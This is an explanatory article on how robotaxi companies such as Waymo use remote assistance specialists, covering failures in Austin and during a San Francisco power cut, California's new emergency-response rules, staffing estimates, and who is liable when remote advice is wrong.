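The companies assured Markey that their cars would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox made the broadest promise, writing that a robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". But a robotaxi can check guidance only against what its sensors and software have detected, and it asks for help when that information may not be enough.

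Waymo claims, more narrowly, that it designed its ADS to refuse unsafe path suggestions and tests this in every software release. In a video the company cites, a specialist suggests a route and the car waits because a cyclist is about to ride across it. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space and then merges. Waymo chose this example, but the behaviour is plausible because a planner checks its path for cyclists many times a second anyway.

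How well the check works depends on the type of advice.

| Advice | What the car can check | What it may be unable to check |
|---|---|---|
| "The bus's signals are off" | Whether it detects the signals clearly | The very fact it asked about |
| "The left lane is closed" | Whether other cars are using the lane | Whether a crew has closed it further ahead |
| "Use the right lane" | Whether the lane is free and the map allows it | Whether the lane leads past the roadworks |
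| "Follow this path" | Whether the path hits anything it has detected | Hazards it has missed |

In Austin, a collision check would probably have found nothing wrong, because nobody was in the car's way when it passed the bus. The law makes drivers stop because a child may suddenly run into the road, so an empty path is not enough to make passing safe.

Waymo told Markey that the ADS will respond appropriately if the world around the car changes while the car is in contact with a specialist. Checking for changes would not have helped in Austin either, because the signals were active before, during and after the question, and the answer was wrong from the start.

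Some invented numbers show why an uncertain car can hardly resist a wrong answer. Suppose the ADS estimates a 70% chance that a bus's signals are active. It asks a specialist who is right 98% of the time, whether the signals are on or off. If the specialist answers that they are off, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.70 × 0.02) / (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.98) ≈ 0.045

The chance that the signals are active falls from 70% to 4.5%. If the ADS had started at 99%, the same answer would have lowered the chance only to about 67%, and the car could reasonably have rejected the advice. This kind of check therefore works best when the car is already nearly certain and has little need to ask, and it weakens as the car becomes less sure.

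How the software uses the answer also matters. If it treats "No" as one more piece of evidence, as in the calculation, the remaining 4.5% risk may still be too high for the car to pass a school bus. If the answer replaces the car's own estimate, the software no longer accounts for that risk. Waymo hasn't said which its software does.

If the company set the limit for passing a bus at 1%, one "No" would not be enough, and the car would have to stay put or ask again. A "No" from a second, equally accurate specialist would reduce the probability to about 0.1% if the two made mistakes independently. But if a passing lorry hid the stop arm in the video, both could miss it for the same reason. Giving the second specialist a later view of the bus, or a view from another camera, would help.

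Asking twice would be a poor rule for every request. During the San Francisco power cut, confirmation requests that had become unnecessary helped to block the streets. But far fewer requests involve stopped school buses, and a bus usually moves on after a minute or two. For these requests, the car could require two answers telling it to go before it moves, while one answer telling it to wait would be enough to keep it stopped.

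The car can also keep checking its camera images after a specialist answers. As it approaches a bus, the stop arm appears larger in those images, and the ADS may recognise what it couldn't identify from further away. It should then stop again, even if the specialist said the signals were off. The car in Austin drove past with the stop arms still out, so either its software still didn't recognise them or it gave the agent's answer more weight.

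## When someone has to come to the car

When a robotaxi can't act on a remote specialist's advice, someone has to go to the car and move it. This can happen when two robotaxis have collided in a narrow street, or when the planner rejects every path the specialist proposes. The person who moves the car may be a member of the company's roadside crew, a tow truck driver, or a police officer or firefighter who needs the road.

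### From the specialist to a roadside crew

Waymo has a US-based Event Response Team for such cases, made up of its most experienced remote agents. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, the team mainly handles events in the field, such as collisions, towing and encounters with police. This work, which can include talking a firefighter through the controls, ties up an agent for much longer than an ordinary request, which can take only a few seconds.

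The company can then send its own roadside crew or a tow truck. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

A field crew has to get through the same traffic as everyone else. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which was also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes one case from that evening. At 5:14 p.m. dispatchers sent an ambulance, and a disabled Waymo car blocked it on the way. City staff first called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and asked the company to move the car. At 5:55 they called again to ask when the field team would arrive. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A quicker answer on the phone would have helped, but someone would still have had to reach the car.

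### How an officer takes over the car

San Francisco's firefighters start with hand signals, according to the filing. If the car doesn't respond, they talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone, and a representative tries to get it out of the way remotely. If that fails, the company may release the car to the firefighters, who drive it clear. Each failed attempt delays the next, so this order works best when the car usually responds to hand signals.

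An officer can also reach the company by calling a toll-free hotline or scanning a QR code on one of the front side windows. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's staff can then confirm that the car won't move and explain how to disengage the ADS, disconnect the power or take manual control. The confirmation protects the officer, who may be leaning into the car.

Waymo's guide for emergency crews in Texas covers checking for passengers, making sure the car won't drive itself, working the electronic gear selector and parking brake, and towing. Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024) describes the Jaguar I-PACE, which an officer can drive like any other automatic once the automated driving system is off. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so an officer couldn't drive it, and Tesla would have to move it remotely or send a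 truck.

Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person, at more than 150 agencies. The testing company TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's programme. Waymo (2024) reports that closed-course tests confirmed the features developed with emergency crews, including secure ways to disengage the ADS manually. These tests can show that the procedure works, but not how long it takes when dozens of people are calling the hotline at once.

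### The ambulance in Austin

Early on Sunday 1 March 2026, a mass shooting in Austin killed three people and put 14 in hospital. A Waymo car on its way to a passenger nearby tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. In a bystander's video, a woman pleads with the car to go.

A police officer reached the car about 30 seconds into the video, scanned the QR code, and got in about 30 seconds later. He then spent nearly a minute in contact with Waymo to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police say the delay had no serious consequences.

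This was close to the best case for the procedure. An officer was already nearby, knew what to do and reached the company quickly. He still needed about 90 seconds to move a car that a human driver would probably have moved as soon as somebody shouted. An ambulance on an empty street at three in the morning, with no officer nearby, could wait much longer.

Axios describes the car as stuck between two things it was trying to do at once. The planner may have found no acceptable path, in which case it would need to accept tighter manoeuvres in an emergency. Or it may have kept switching between finishing the turn and giving way to the ambulance, which would call for a planner that commits to a choice.

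In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon and colleagues recommend that cars learn to follow spoken instructions from people at the scene. A car that could do so might have moved when the bystander first called out to it. But they warn that existing systems have mostly been shown to work in simulations or constrained settings, and that spoken commands can be incomplete or contradict one another. Spoken commands also raise the same problem of authority as hand signals, since anyone on the pavement can shout "go". The QR code is slower, but it connects the person who wants to move the car with a human at the company.

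### When robotaxis trap other drivers

On 6 December 2025, two empty Waymo cars were turning round on a dead-end street in San Francisco when they made what the company called "minor contact at low speed". A third, coming downhill, couldn't get past them. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* describes a resident who came out of his garage and said he was just trying to leave. A man in a yellow vest later came to deal with the cars. KTVU doesn't report how long the street was blocked.

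If two human drivers had bumped each other in that street, they would have looked at the damage and one of them would have backed up. Waymo designs its cars to pull over after a collision, but a car in a dead end with another car against its bumper may have no room to do so. Remote advice is also less useful here, because each car's safe path depends on the other staying still.

The longest of these cases rests on one person's account. In a 91-second video posted on 20 May 2026, a woman who calls herself Emily says she has been stuck between two Waymo cars at a traffic light for 50 minutes. Wilson (2026) writes in *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* that she called 911 and learned that someone else had already reported the cars and an officer was on the way. One of the cars then backed up, which opened a gap, and a woman from the car behind got out and directed her through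 it.

She also says that the light had gone through probably ten cycles, which doesn't fit well with her figure of 50 minutes. City traffic lights usually take one or two minutes per cycle, so ten cycles would take 10 to 20 minutes. She may have lost count of the cycles or overestimated the time. The video shows that the cars were in her way, but it is too short to show how long they had been there, and Wilson's article includes no reply from Waymo.

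Even 10 minutes is a long time to block a lane. A stranger's hand signals ended Emily's wait before any officer did, and the two women needed only a few gestures to do what neither car had managed.

### Whether stopping is safe

Tandon and colleagues use cases like these to argue against treating the minimal risk condition, in which the car stops, as the safe response to uncertainty. They write that in an emergency "stopping is not equivalent to safety".

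Their evidence is a table of 11 entries, drawn from news reports, public hearings and city documents from 2022 to 2026. One entry covers about ten robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets, and another covers the Austin ambulance. The researchers attribute each entry to a failure of perception, planning or control, and suggest an improvement for each.

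The table is a weaker case against stopping than its title suggests. One entry concerns a delivery robot that got in a fire engine's way. Two others describe cars that kept moving when they should have stopped. In one, a car drove away from police officers, and in the other, cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires. A fourth entry describes a robotaxi that was moving when it dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit. Five of the 11 entries come from one California Assembly committee hearing in April 2024. The sorting into perception, planning and control is also partly guesswork, because outsiders can rarely see what the software detected.

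The table also can't show how often stops cause trouble, because the researchers chose publicly documented failures. A car that stopped at the kerb for a minute without causing trouble would not have been included. The researchers say their cases are a small sample and not comprehensive, although they also say they aimed for a representative one. An entry may cover one event or many, as with the city's 2023 complaint that robotaxis had "repeatedly" made unplanned stops in traffic lanes.

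Austin's public record of complaints has similar limits. It listed 172 incidents involving Waymo cars between July 2024 and March 2026, and the city classed 58 of them (33.7%) as safety issues, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo*. The record includes only what residents and city departments reported, and without the number of trips or stops, we can't tell whether 172 is high or low.

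The usual reply is that a stopped car seldom injures anyone. Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse in the city than human drivers. If that is partly because the cars stop when in doubt, a few blocked streets may be acceptable. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies automated vehicles, told KTVU that the well-known incidents are "growing pains" and that the cars are safer than human drivers.

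The power cut allows a rough estimate of how often a stop affects an emergency. Fire department records list three incidents in which Waymo's cars hindered emergency crews, or about one for every 530 stops the company counted. The true share is probably higher, because the city says its staff put their main duties ahead of recording such problems. People reported 42 incidents with automated vehicles to the city that day, and about eight of those reports (20%) mentioned emergency services. If all eight were real and separate incidents, the figure would be about one in 200 stops.

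So the reply is right about most stops. But crash statistics don't count the harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. A stopped car can also contribute to a crash it isn't part of, as happened when the SUV swerved around the Waymo car near the Golden Gate Bridge.

Cooper Lohr, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, told Axios that a system that can't handle flashing lights and sirens in a crisis should be out of service until its company proves that it can. Taking the cars off the road would probably do more harm than good if passengers switched to human-driven cars and Waymo's crash figures are even roughly right. But the companies don't have to accept blocked ambulances to avoid crashes. A car can stop when it is uncertain and still choose a place where a fire engine can get past. When a siren approaches, it can also make a slow, awkward manoeuvre that it would otherwise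 reject.

### Who does the work in an emergency

On 2 March 2026, a committee of San Francisco's supervisors held a hearing on what had happened during the power cut. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, and other officials complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". Patrick Rabbitt of the fire department said that his crews can't always reach Waymo by phone, and that even when they do, its remote staff sometimes can't move the car.

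Waymo's own crews and tow trucks handled most of the retrievals that night. They made 62, and the company knew of only two other cases, in which first responders had moved a car. In its filing, the city counts at least four such cases and says many others probably went unrecorded.

Besides moving cars, the city also had to phone Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls. One call lasted 53 minutes. Some news reports say the dispatcher was on hold the whole time, while the city's filing says "most of that time". The same department took 3,978 emergency calls that day, 43% more than on an average day, so the dispatchers waiting for Waymo were needed elsewhere.

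Thirty-one calls in five hours is about one every ten minutes, which a hotline with even two or three people free to answer should be able to handle. Either many other people, such as officers in the street, were also calling, or the staff who should have answered were busy with the cars. If the same staff handle both the hotline and the cars, a surge in one will slow the other when the city needs both.

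During a fire on Grant Avenue, the city told automated vehicle companies at 5:32 p.m. and again at 5:37 to avoid the area, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the fire department's units. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 about a car that was keeping a fire engine from the scene, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

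The city had bypassed the hotline before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting an effective response, and Waymo addressed the problem only after a text from the mayor. Waymo had therefore been warned about the hotline before December.

At the hearing, Waymo apologised. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, said the company took "full responsibility for the communication gaps". He said Waymo had updated how its cars handle dark traffic lights, revised its procedures for power cuts and improved staffing for major incidents, but he couldn't say how many people it had added.

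Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that some of the remote staff were in the Philippines. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, replied that their location had not contributed to the problem. Jain was probably right, since the cars were waiting for a specialist to become free. Mahmood would have done better to ask about the size of the Event Response Team, which works in the United States anyway.

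The city's departments also wanted their "avoid the area" messages to feed directly into Waymo's software. Cooper said he couldn't commit to that at the hearing, but the company was willing to discuss it. Within two months, California's DMV adopted rules that gave companies less choice.

### What California now requires

California's Assembly Bill 1777, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2024, requires companies that operate driverless cars to keep a telephone line for emergency officials whenever one of their cars is on a public road. The line must be free to public agencies. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, a remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds and have "situational awareness" of all the company's cars. Each car must also carry a two-way voice device so that an official beside it can talk to the company, according to a summary by the California State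 Assembly. These requirements apply from 1 July 2026.

The limit covers how quickly an operator must answer the call, but not how quickly it must move the car. It would have spared dispatchers most of their time on hold during the power cut, but an operator can meet it and still have no crew within half an hour's drive. The law also requires operators to be able to immobilise a car, which helps when a robotaxi is about to drive into an emergency scene but not when it is already blocking an ambulance.

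The DMV's regulations come closer to addressing the second problem. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that companies must give first responders access to a manual override and annually update their plans for working with responders. Local emergency officials can also electronically close an area to automated vehicles. A company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, and no others may enter until the incident is over.

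On Grant Avenue, such an order at 5:32 p.m. would have required Waymo to direct its cars out by 5:34, nine minutes before the dispatcher had to call. The order might have worked for a car that was still moving, but a car waiting at a dark junction for a specialist's answer might have received it and stayed where it was. The rule is therefore most useful if officials issue the order before the cars get stuck, which is harder in a shooting than in a planned closure.

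AB 1777 also lets California police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when they see an apparent traffic violation. The notices can cover violations of the state's vehicle code and local traffic ordinances, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 38752* (2024). Previously, police could ticket only a licensed driver, so officers in San Bruno who saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn in 2025 could not issue a ticket.

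These notices work differently from traffic tickets, though headlines call them tickets. The company must pass the notice to the DMV, normally within 72 hours. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, the company may contest the alleged violation, and the notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. The DMV then reviews the incident and investigates if necessary. Land Line, a magazine for lorry drivers, reported early criticism that the law doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice, or to one that fails to pass it on.

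The regulations partly answer that criticism. When public safety requires it, the DMV may now limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast or in what weather its cars drive. Repeated notices for the same mistake could give it grounds to do so. Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor at San Jose State University, argues in CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* that such pressure is the only way to make companies improve.

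The effect of the notices is hard to judge because none issued since July appears to have become public by the end of November 2026, and no count seems to have been published. The DMV's freeway ban in November followed widely reported incidents, so it is not evidence that police have begun to use their new power.

Notices may also do little about stuck cars. The DMV describes them as a response to moving violations, such as running a red light, and a car that has stopped and can't continue fits that description less clearly. The new reporting duties may help more. Companies must report immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a summary of the past year's immobilisations with an original application for a deployment permit. San Francisco has asked a second state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, to reject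 the industry's claims that data on stoppages are confidential. Anyone with the number, place and length of the stops, and the miles driven, could work out how often robotaxis get stuck and how long they block the road.

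## How far robotaxis depend on remote staff, and who answers for them

All seven driverless-vehicle companies that answered Senator Edward Markey in 2026 keep people on duty to help their vehicles. The companies give some of their reasons in their letters. Outsiders have suggested others, and a few follow from how the cars and the business work.

### Why companies keep people available

The companies mostly describe remote assistance as a source of extra context. In its letter to Markey, Waymo calls it "a helpful safety redundancy" for ambiguous situations. Interiano compares Aurora's specialists to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers, and Motional says remote help makes its service more predictable.

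Miller (2026) argues in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* that the range of possible road situations is effectively infinite, so a company that waited for software that could handle them all would never start a service.

Rare situations are a problem because a fleet can meet many of them in total, yet meet each kind too seldom to give engineers many examples for training and testing. To use invented numbers, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would then meet about 4,000 odd situations a week, but any one kind only about 21 times a year. A person can work out how to get past a mattress lying across tram tracks without ever having seen one there before.

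A short wait also usually does less harm than a wrong guess, since a ten-second question delays a passenger and perhaps a few drivers behind, while guessing wrong at a closed road could injure a worker. None of the companies sets out this calculation, but it fits the way their cars stop or slow down to request help. Miller says that a car without help would either freeze or go ahead with unwarranted confidence.

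Miller also expects each difficult case to become training data, so that the cars need less help later. Motional says it does this with plans that its staff have reviewed. Aurora says only that it reviews recorded sessions to improve its product. The other companies probably learn from their specialists' answers too, since it would be wasteful not to.

If so, the need for specialists should shrink. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, doubts that it will disappear soon. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he writes that the industry seems to think its remote assistants "will evaporate any month now", and that it was already wrong about this a year earlier. Falling request rates don't contradict him, because a company that halves its requests per mile while doubling its mileage needs as many specialists as before, and a new city brings situations that the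 old ones didn't.

Money is probably another reason, although no company mentions it in its letter. Waymo had about 3,000 cars and 70 specialists on duty in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. At that ratio, even a well-paid specialist costs far less per car than a driver would.

### How often the cars get help

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its vehicles receive help. Waymo and Tesla said the figures would give competitors an advantage. May Mobility objected that its rate keeps changing as the technology improves, and that companies' figures aren't comparable because there is no standard way to calculate them.

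The objection that companies' figures aren't comparable has some merit. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before anyone answers, so counting requests would make them look far more dependent on remote staff than counting answers would. Companies could solve this by using common definitions and reporting requests, answers, and answers that changed what the car did, each per thousand miles. A regulator could collect the numbers in confidence if publishing them would help competitors.

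Missy Cummings, the former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, suspects a different motive. She told Wired that disclosure would show "how not-capable these systems really are", according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. The refusals are consistent with her explanation, but a company whose cars rarely needed help might also refuse to disclose this, to hide its progress from rivals.

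Markey's office is only partly right to argue that the missing figures raise questions about the cars' true level of autonomy. An automation level depends on who drives and who deals with failures, so a car could ask for advice every mile and still be Level 4. How often it asks matters more for predicting what happens when the specialists are overloaded or the network fails.

In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, chief executive of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, wrote that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time on average. The company told CNBC that a car started a session every four to five miles. The two figures are compatible, since a car travelling at 20 mph covers 4.5 miles in 13.5 minutes, and 3% of that time is a session of about 24 seconds. General Motors has since closed the service, so the figures describe one company's software from three years ago and can't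 be used as estimates for Waymo today.

### An upper bound from Waymo's figures

Waymo's refusal still leaves enough public information to calculate a limit. In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 specialists on duty at any given time, 3,000 vehicles and more than four million miles a week. There are 168 hours in a week, so the fleet was covering about 23,800 miles every hour. If the cars averaged 20 mph, including time at traffic lights, about 1,190 of them were driving at an average moment. With each specialist helping one car, the largest share of driving time that could receive help is:

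70 / 1,190 ≈ 5.9%

The 20 mph is an assumption, and the result depends on it.

| Assumed average speed | Cars driving at an average moment | Most driving time that specialists could assist |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 1,587 | 4.4% |
| 20 mph | 1,190 | 5.9% |
| 30 mph | 794 | 8.8% |

The limit is an average over the week. If staffing stays at 70 all night while most of the cars are parked, specialists could assist a larger share of the driving at 4 a.m. and a smaller share at rush hour. The limit also holds only if a specialist never helps two cars at once. That seems a reasonable assumption for Waymo, which matches each request with an available agent.

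The true share is probably well below 6%. Specialists can't be busy every second, or every new request would have to wait. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, whose members may spend a long time on one collision. Some requests don't concern driving, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car or whether the seats are clean. The 70 specialists' entire working time averages about 106 seconds a ride across 400,000 rides a week.

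If Waymo's figures are accurate, people can't be secretly driving the cars most of the time, but the cars could still be contacting remote staff often. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 specialists working without a pause could handle 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drove. That would be more often than Cruise's cars asked for help in 2023.

The calculation also doesn't measure dependence directly. A car that waits four minutes for a five-second answer has received five seconds of help but depended on the specialist for all four minutes.

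Robotaxis ask for help at unusual moments, so the small share of time they spend getting help can include the most important decisions. A ten-second question takes up less than 1% of a 20-minute ride, but the answer may determine whether the car passes a stopped school bus, and in Austin a wrong answer led a car to do so.

The February limit shouldn't be applied to the fleet at the end of 2026. Rivers counts 4,488 vehicles, and Hubbard puts Waymo's rides in California alone at about 357,000 a week in September, nearly as many as Waymo gave in the whole country in February. No newer count of specialists appears to be public. If Waymo still had only 70 on duty, each would cover about 64 cars instead of 43. Waymo told Markey that its staffing would depend on the number of requests, not the number of miles, so the growth of the fleet doesn't show how many more people it has hired, if any.

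### Whether a specialist is a driver

The dispute over whether remote specialists are drivers centers on the "dynamic driving task", the engineering term for the moment-to-moment work of driving. It includes watching the road and responding to what happens there, as well as steering, braking and accelerating. Waymo says its ADS performs all of this work and that its specialists give "advice, not control".

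Koopman thinks advice can amount to driving. At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the car is always "in charge" of the dynamic driving task. Koopman points out that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it. A specialist who tells the car what colour a traffic light is has done part of a driver's job, and Koopman says this happened in a reported Waymo mishap.

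Waymo also described the specialist's answer as "just one additional input". Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input, because in modern cars a computer combines it with others to set how much power reaches the wheels. He argues that supplying a single input can be enough to make someone a driver.

A remote specialist who suggests a path isn't much like a driver, because the car's planner can check the path. The specialist's role is much closer to a driver's when the car can't tell whether a bus's lights are flashing, because the specialist then supplies the fact that determines whether the car moves.

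Koopman suggests that Waymo's cars may drop to Level 2 for tens of seconds while they receive help, then return to Level 4. This part of his argument is weaker, because Level 2 requires a human driver to supervise the automation the whole time and be ready to intervene at once. A specialist who joins for a few seconds, and may be looking at a recording, doesn't provide that supervision.

He also challenged Waymo to state in writing that its assistants are not drivers. Waymo came close less than two weeks later, when it told Markey that the assistants "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". This statement clearly denies remote driving, but the word "directly" means it does not rule out the indirect influence that Koopman has in mind.

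Waymo also cites a 2025 audit of its remote assistance programme by the testing company TÜV SÜD. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and examined, among other things, whether the work counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving. Waymo says they confirmed that its practices follow the industry's best-practice guide.

The audit is useful evidence that the specialists do what Waymo says they do. It can't settle whether that work should count as driving, because an industry consortium wrote the guide. The distinction between remote assistance and remote control may well be sensible, but companies that benefit from it helped to define it. Aurora, a member of the consortium, says it "led the charge" to create definitions that separate the two.

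Miller compares remote assistance with air traffic control and with a dispatcher whom a taxi driver radios about a confusing situation. The taxi comparison is closer, because the driver can ignore the dispatcher, who clearly isn't driving the car. The air traffic control analogy doesn't help Waymo much, since controllers watch aircraft continuously and pilots must normally follow their instructions.

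Whether a remote worker counts as a driver matters to the public mainly because of the legal duties and penalties involved. A driver needs a licence, has to obey drink-driving laws and can be personally penalised for illegally passing a school bus. It would be harsh to impose all of that on someone in another state who answered one badly worded question, because the company chose the question, the camera view and how much weight the software gives the answer.

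The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith avoids this problem. He told the Senate committee that "the companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers," according to CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*. This seems the best answer, because it leaves the company responsible whether the mistake came from the software or the specialist. It is also compatible with Koopman's conclusion that the real question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

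### The specialists in the Philippines

At the same hearing, Markey asked Peña where the specialists were. Peña said that some worked abroad, then that they were in the Philippines. The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026) reports that he didn't have exact numbers. Waymo later told Markey that about half of its specialists work in two Philippine cities and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The other six companies keep theirs in the United States.

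Markey objects that overseas staff may be unfamiliar with American roads, receive outdated information and create opportunities for hackers. He also criticises companies for automating driving jobs while paying people abroad less to support the cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) notes that a Republican congressman, Buddy Carter, has also raised concerns about overseas staff.

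Waymo answers that its staff in the Philippines hold local driving licences, have clean driving records and have at least upper-intermediate English. They train on American road rules, and all agents retrain every six months. Agents in the United States handle collisions, police and other complex events. Waymo describes the arrangement as part of a worldwide, round-the-clock operation. It doesn't mention time zones, but Manila is 12 to 16 hours ahead of the mainland United States, so staff there can cover the American night during their own day.

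Markey's office calls an American driving licence a basic safety requirement. A licence shows that someone has passed a test on the rules, and a Philippine test wouldn't cover the stop arm on an American school bus. But a licence is a rough measure of whether someone can judge a scene on a screen. Traffic rules also differ between American states, and a Michigan driving test doesn't cover Texas law.

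A footnote in the office's report weakens the case for a strict licence rule. A few of Motional's specialists have no licence because a physical disability prevents them from getting one. The office rightly accepts that this differs from Waymo's policy, because a person who can't press a brake pedal may still understand junctions well. That reasoning makes knowledge of the road the important qualification, and a company could test it directly. A regulator could require every specialist to pass an exam on the rules of each state whose streets they see, wherever they live.

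The extra network delay is a weak objection to using overseas staff, because it adds about a tenth of a second to an exchange that takes several seconds. Cybersecurity is harder to judge from outside. Markey's office warns that foreign laws may govern data at an overseas centre. Waymo says it encrypts all communications, and that its agents use company-managed devices and can open only the tools for which they have a certificate. These measures make an intrusion less likely in any country, but they don't settle whether foreign laws apply to the data.

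The strongest objection to using overseas staff is accountability. Waymo oversees these staff through vendor partners, and its own managers supervise the work. After a serious mistake, a contractor's employee in the Philippines would be harder for American investigators to interview, and for American courts to compel to testify, than a Waymo employee in Michigan. Miller, who otherwise defends remote assistance, agrees that cross-border work makes oversight difficult. Waymo could reduce the problem by accepting full responsibility in its contracts for every answer staff give and by giving investigators the recordings.

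### Who is responsible when advice is wrong

Suppose a specialist wrongly confirms that a road is open, and the robotaxi drives into roadworks and injures a worker. Somebody has to compensate the worker, and a regulator has to decide whether the service is safe enough to continue. The table compares who would answer for the mistake.

| Jurisdiction | Rules for remote staff | Who answers for wrong advice |
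|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No specific standard | The company, through investigations and recalls; state law governs compensation |
| California | Training and permit requirements | The company answers to the regulator; courts decide on compensation |
| Germany | Legal duties and qualifications for a "technical supervisor" | The vehicle's keeper pays without proof of fault; a negligent supervisor may also be liable |
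| United Kingdom | A licensed operator must deal with problems during the journey | The insurer pays first and can recover the money; the operator answers to the regulator |
| UN regulation | Technical and safety-management requirements for manufacturers | Left to national law |
| China | National guidelines limit the number of cars per remote safety operator | Depends on local rules; in Shenzhen, the vehicle's owner or manager |

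In the United States, the injured worker could argue that the company is liable for its employee's negligence, or that the car was defective because it acted on a dangerous answer. American employers are generally liable for mistakes their employees make at work, but less often for mistakes made by an independent contractor's staff. A company might therefore try to shift blame to the vendor that employs its specialists in the Philippines, but the worker could still argue that the car was defective.

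California's vehicle code defines the operator of an autonomous car as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. This points to the company rather than a specialist who answers a question during the trip. Notices under AB 1777 also go to the manufacturer. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that when the DMV found an "imminent hazard" on the freeways in November, its order applied to Waymo.

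The DMV also has some control over the staff. Zoox says it trains its specialists according to the department's testing regulations. Nuro says the DMV reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to the company's permits. A review limited to people in the state would not cover any of Waymo's specialists, since none of its four centres is in California.

American lawmakers have proposed several stricter rules:

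- In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey announced a bill on where specialists work, their qualifications, network delay and reporting. It isn't clear that he had introduced it by the end of November. His separate AV Safety Data Act, which he introduced in January, covers miles, unplanned stoppages and injuries, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).
- The BUILD America 250 Act would require all remote assistants for driverless commercial vehicles to work in the United States or its territories, as Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) explains. It concerns lorries, so it wouldn't affect Waymo's robotaxi staff.
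- California's SB 1246 would require remote drivers to hold a licence and work in the United States, and companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions, according to CalMatters. A violation would carry civil penalties, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) sets out. The committee heard the bill in April.
- A revised bill in Washington, DC, would let the city limit remote operators' hours, set a ratio of operators to cars and require a driving licence, according to Rogers (2026), in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*.

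In his letter to NHTSA, Markey calls remote operators an "important redundancy mechanism" that can create new risks without proper oversight. Of the proposals, reporting and capacity rules look most useful, because reporting would address what is unknown about the service and capacity rules would address what failed in San Francisco. A rule requiring agents to be in the United States would be easy to enforce, but the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was already there.

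A draft House bill could block some of the state and local rules. According to Smart Cities Dive, it would stop states and cities from regulating an automated vehicle whose manufacturer has filed a safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough) with NHTSA. Whether the bill would cover rules for remote staff might depend on whether they count as drivers, which is unresolved. American states have traditionally licensed drivers, while the federal government has regulated vehicles. A company that says its specialists are only part of the vehicle's support system would therefore have a better case against state licensing than one whose specialists are drivers.

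Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, requires a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely approve manoeuvres and switch off the automated driving function. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it proposes a manoeuvre and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. If an instruction would endanger people, the car must refuse it and bring itself to a minimal risk condition. An accompanying ordinance normally requires supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, and a driving licence.

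German law also makes compensation simpler. The vehicle's keeper, usually the operating company, is liable up to a fixed limit even if nobody proves a mistake, and must carry insurance that also covers the supervisor. So the injured worker doesn't need to find out whether the specialist or the software misread the cones. The drawback is that qualified staff are expensive. An engineering degree seems a poor match for a job that is mostly interpreting street scenes, although it may help with technical faults.

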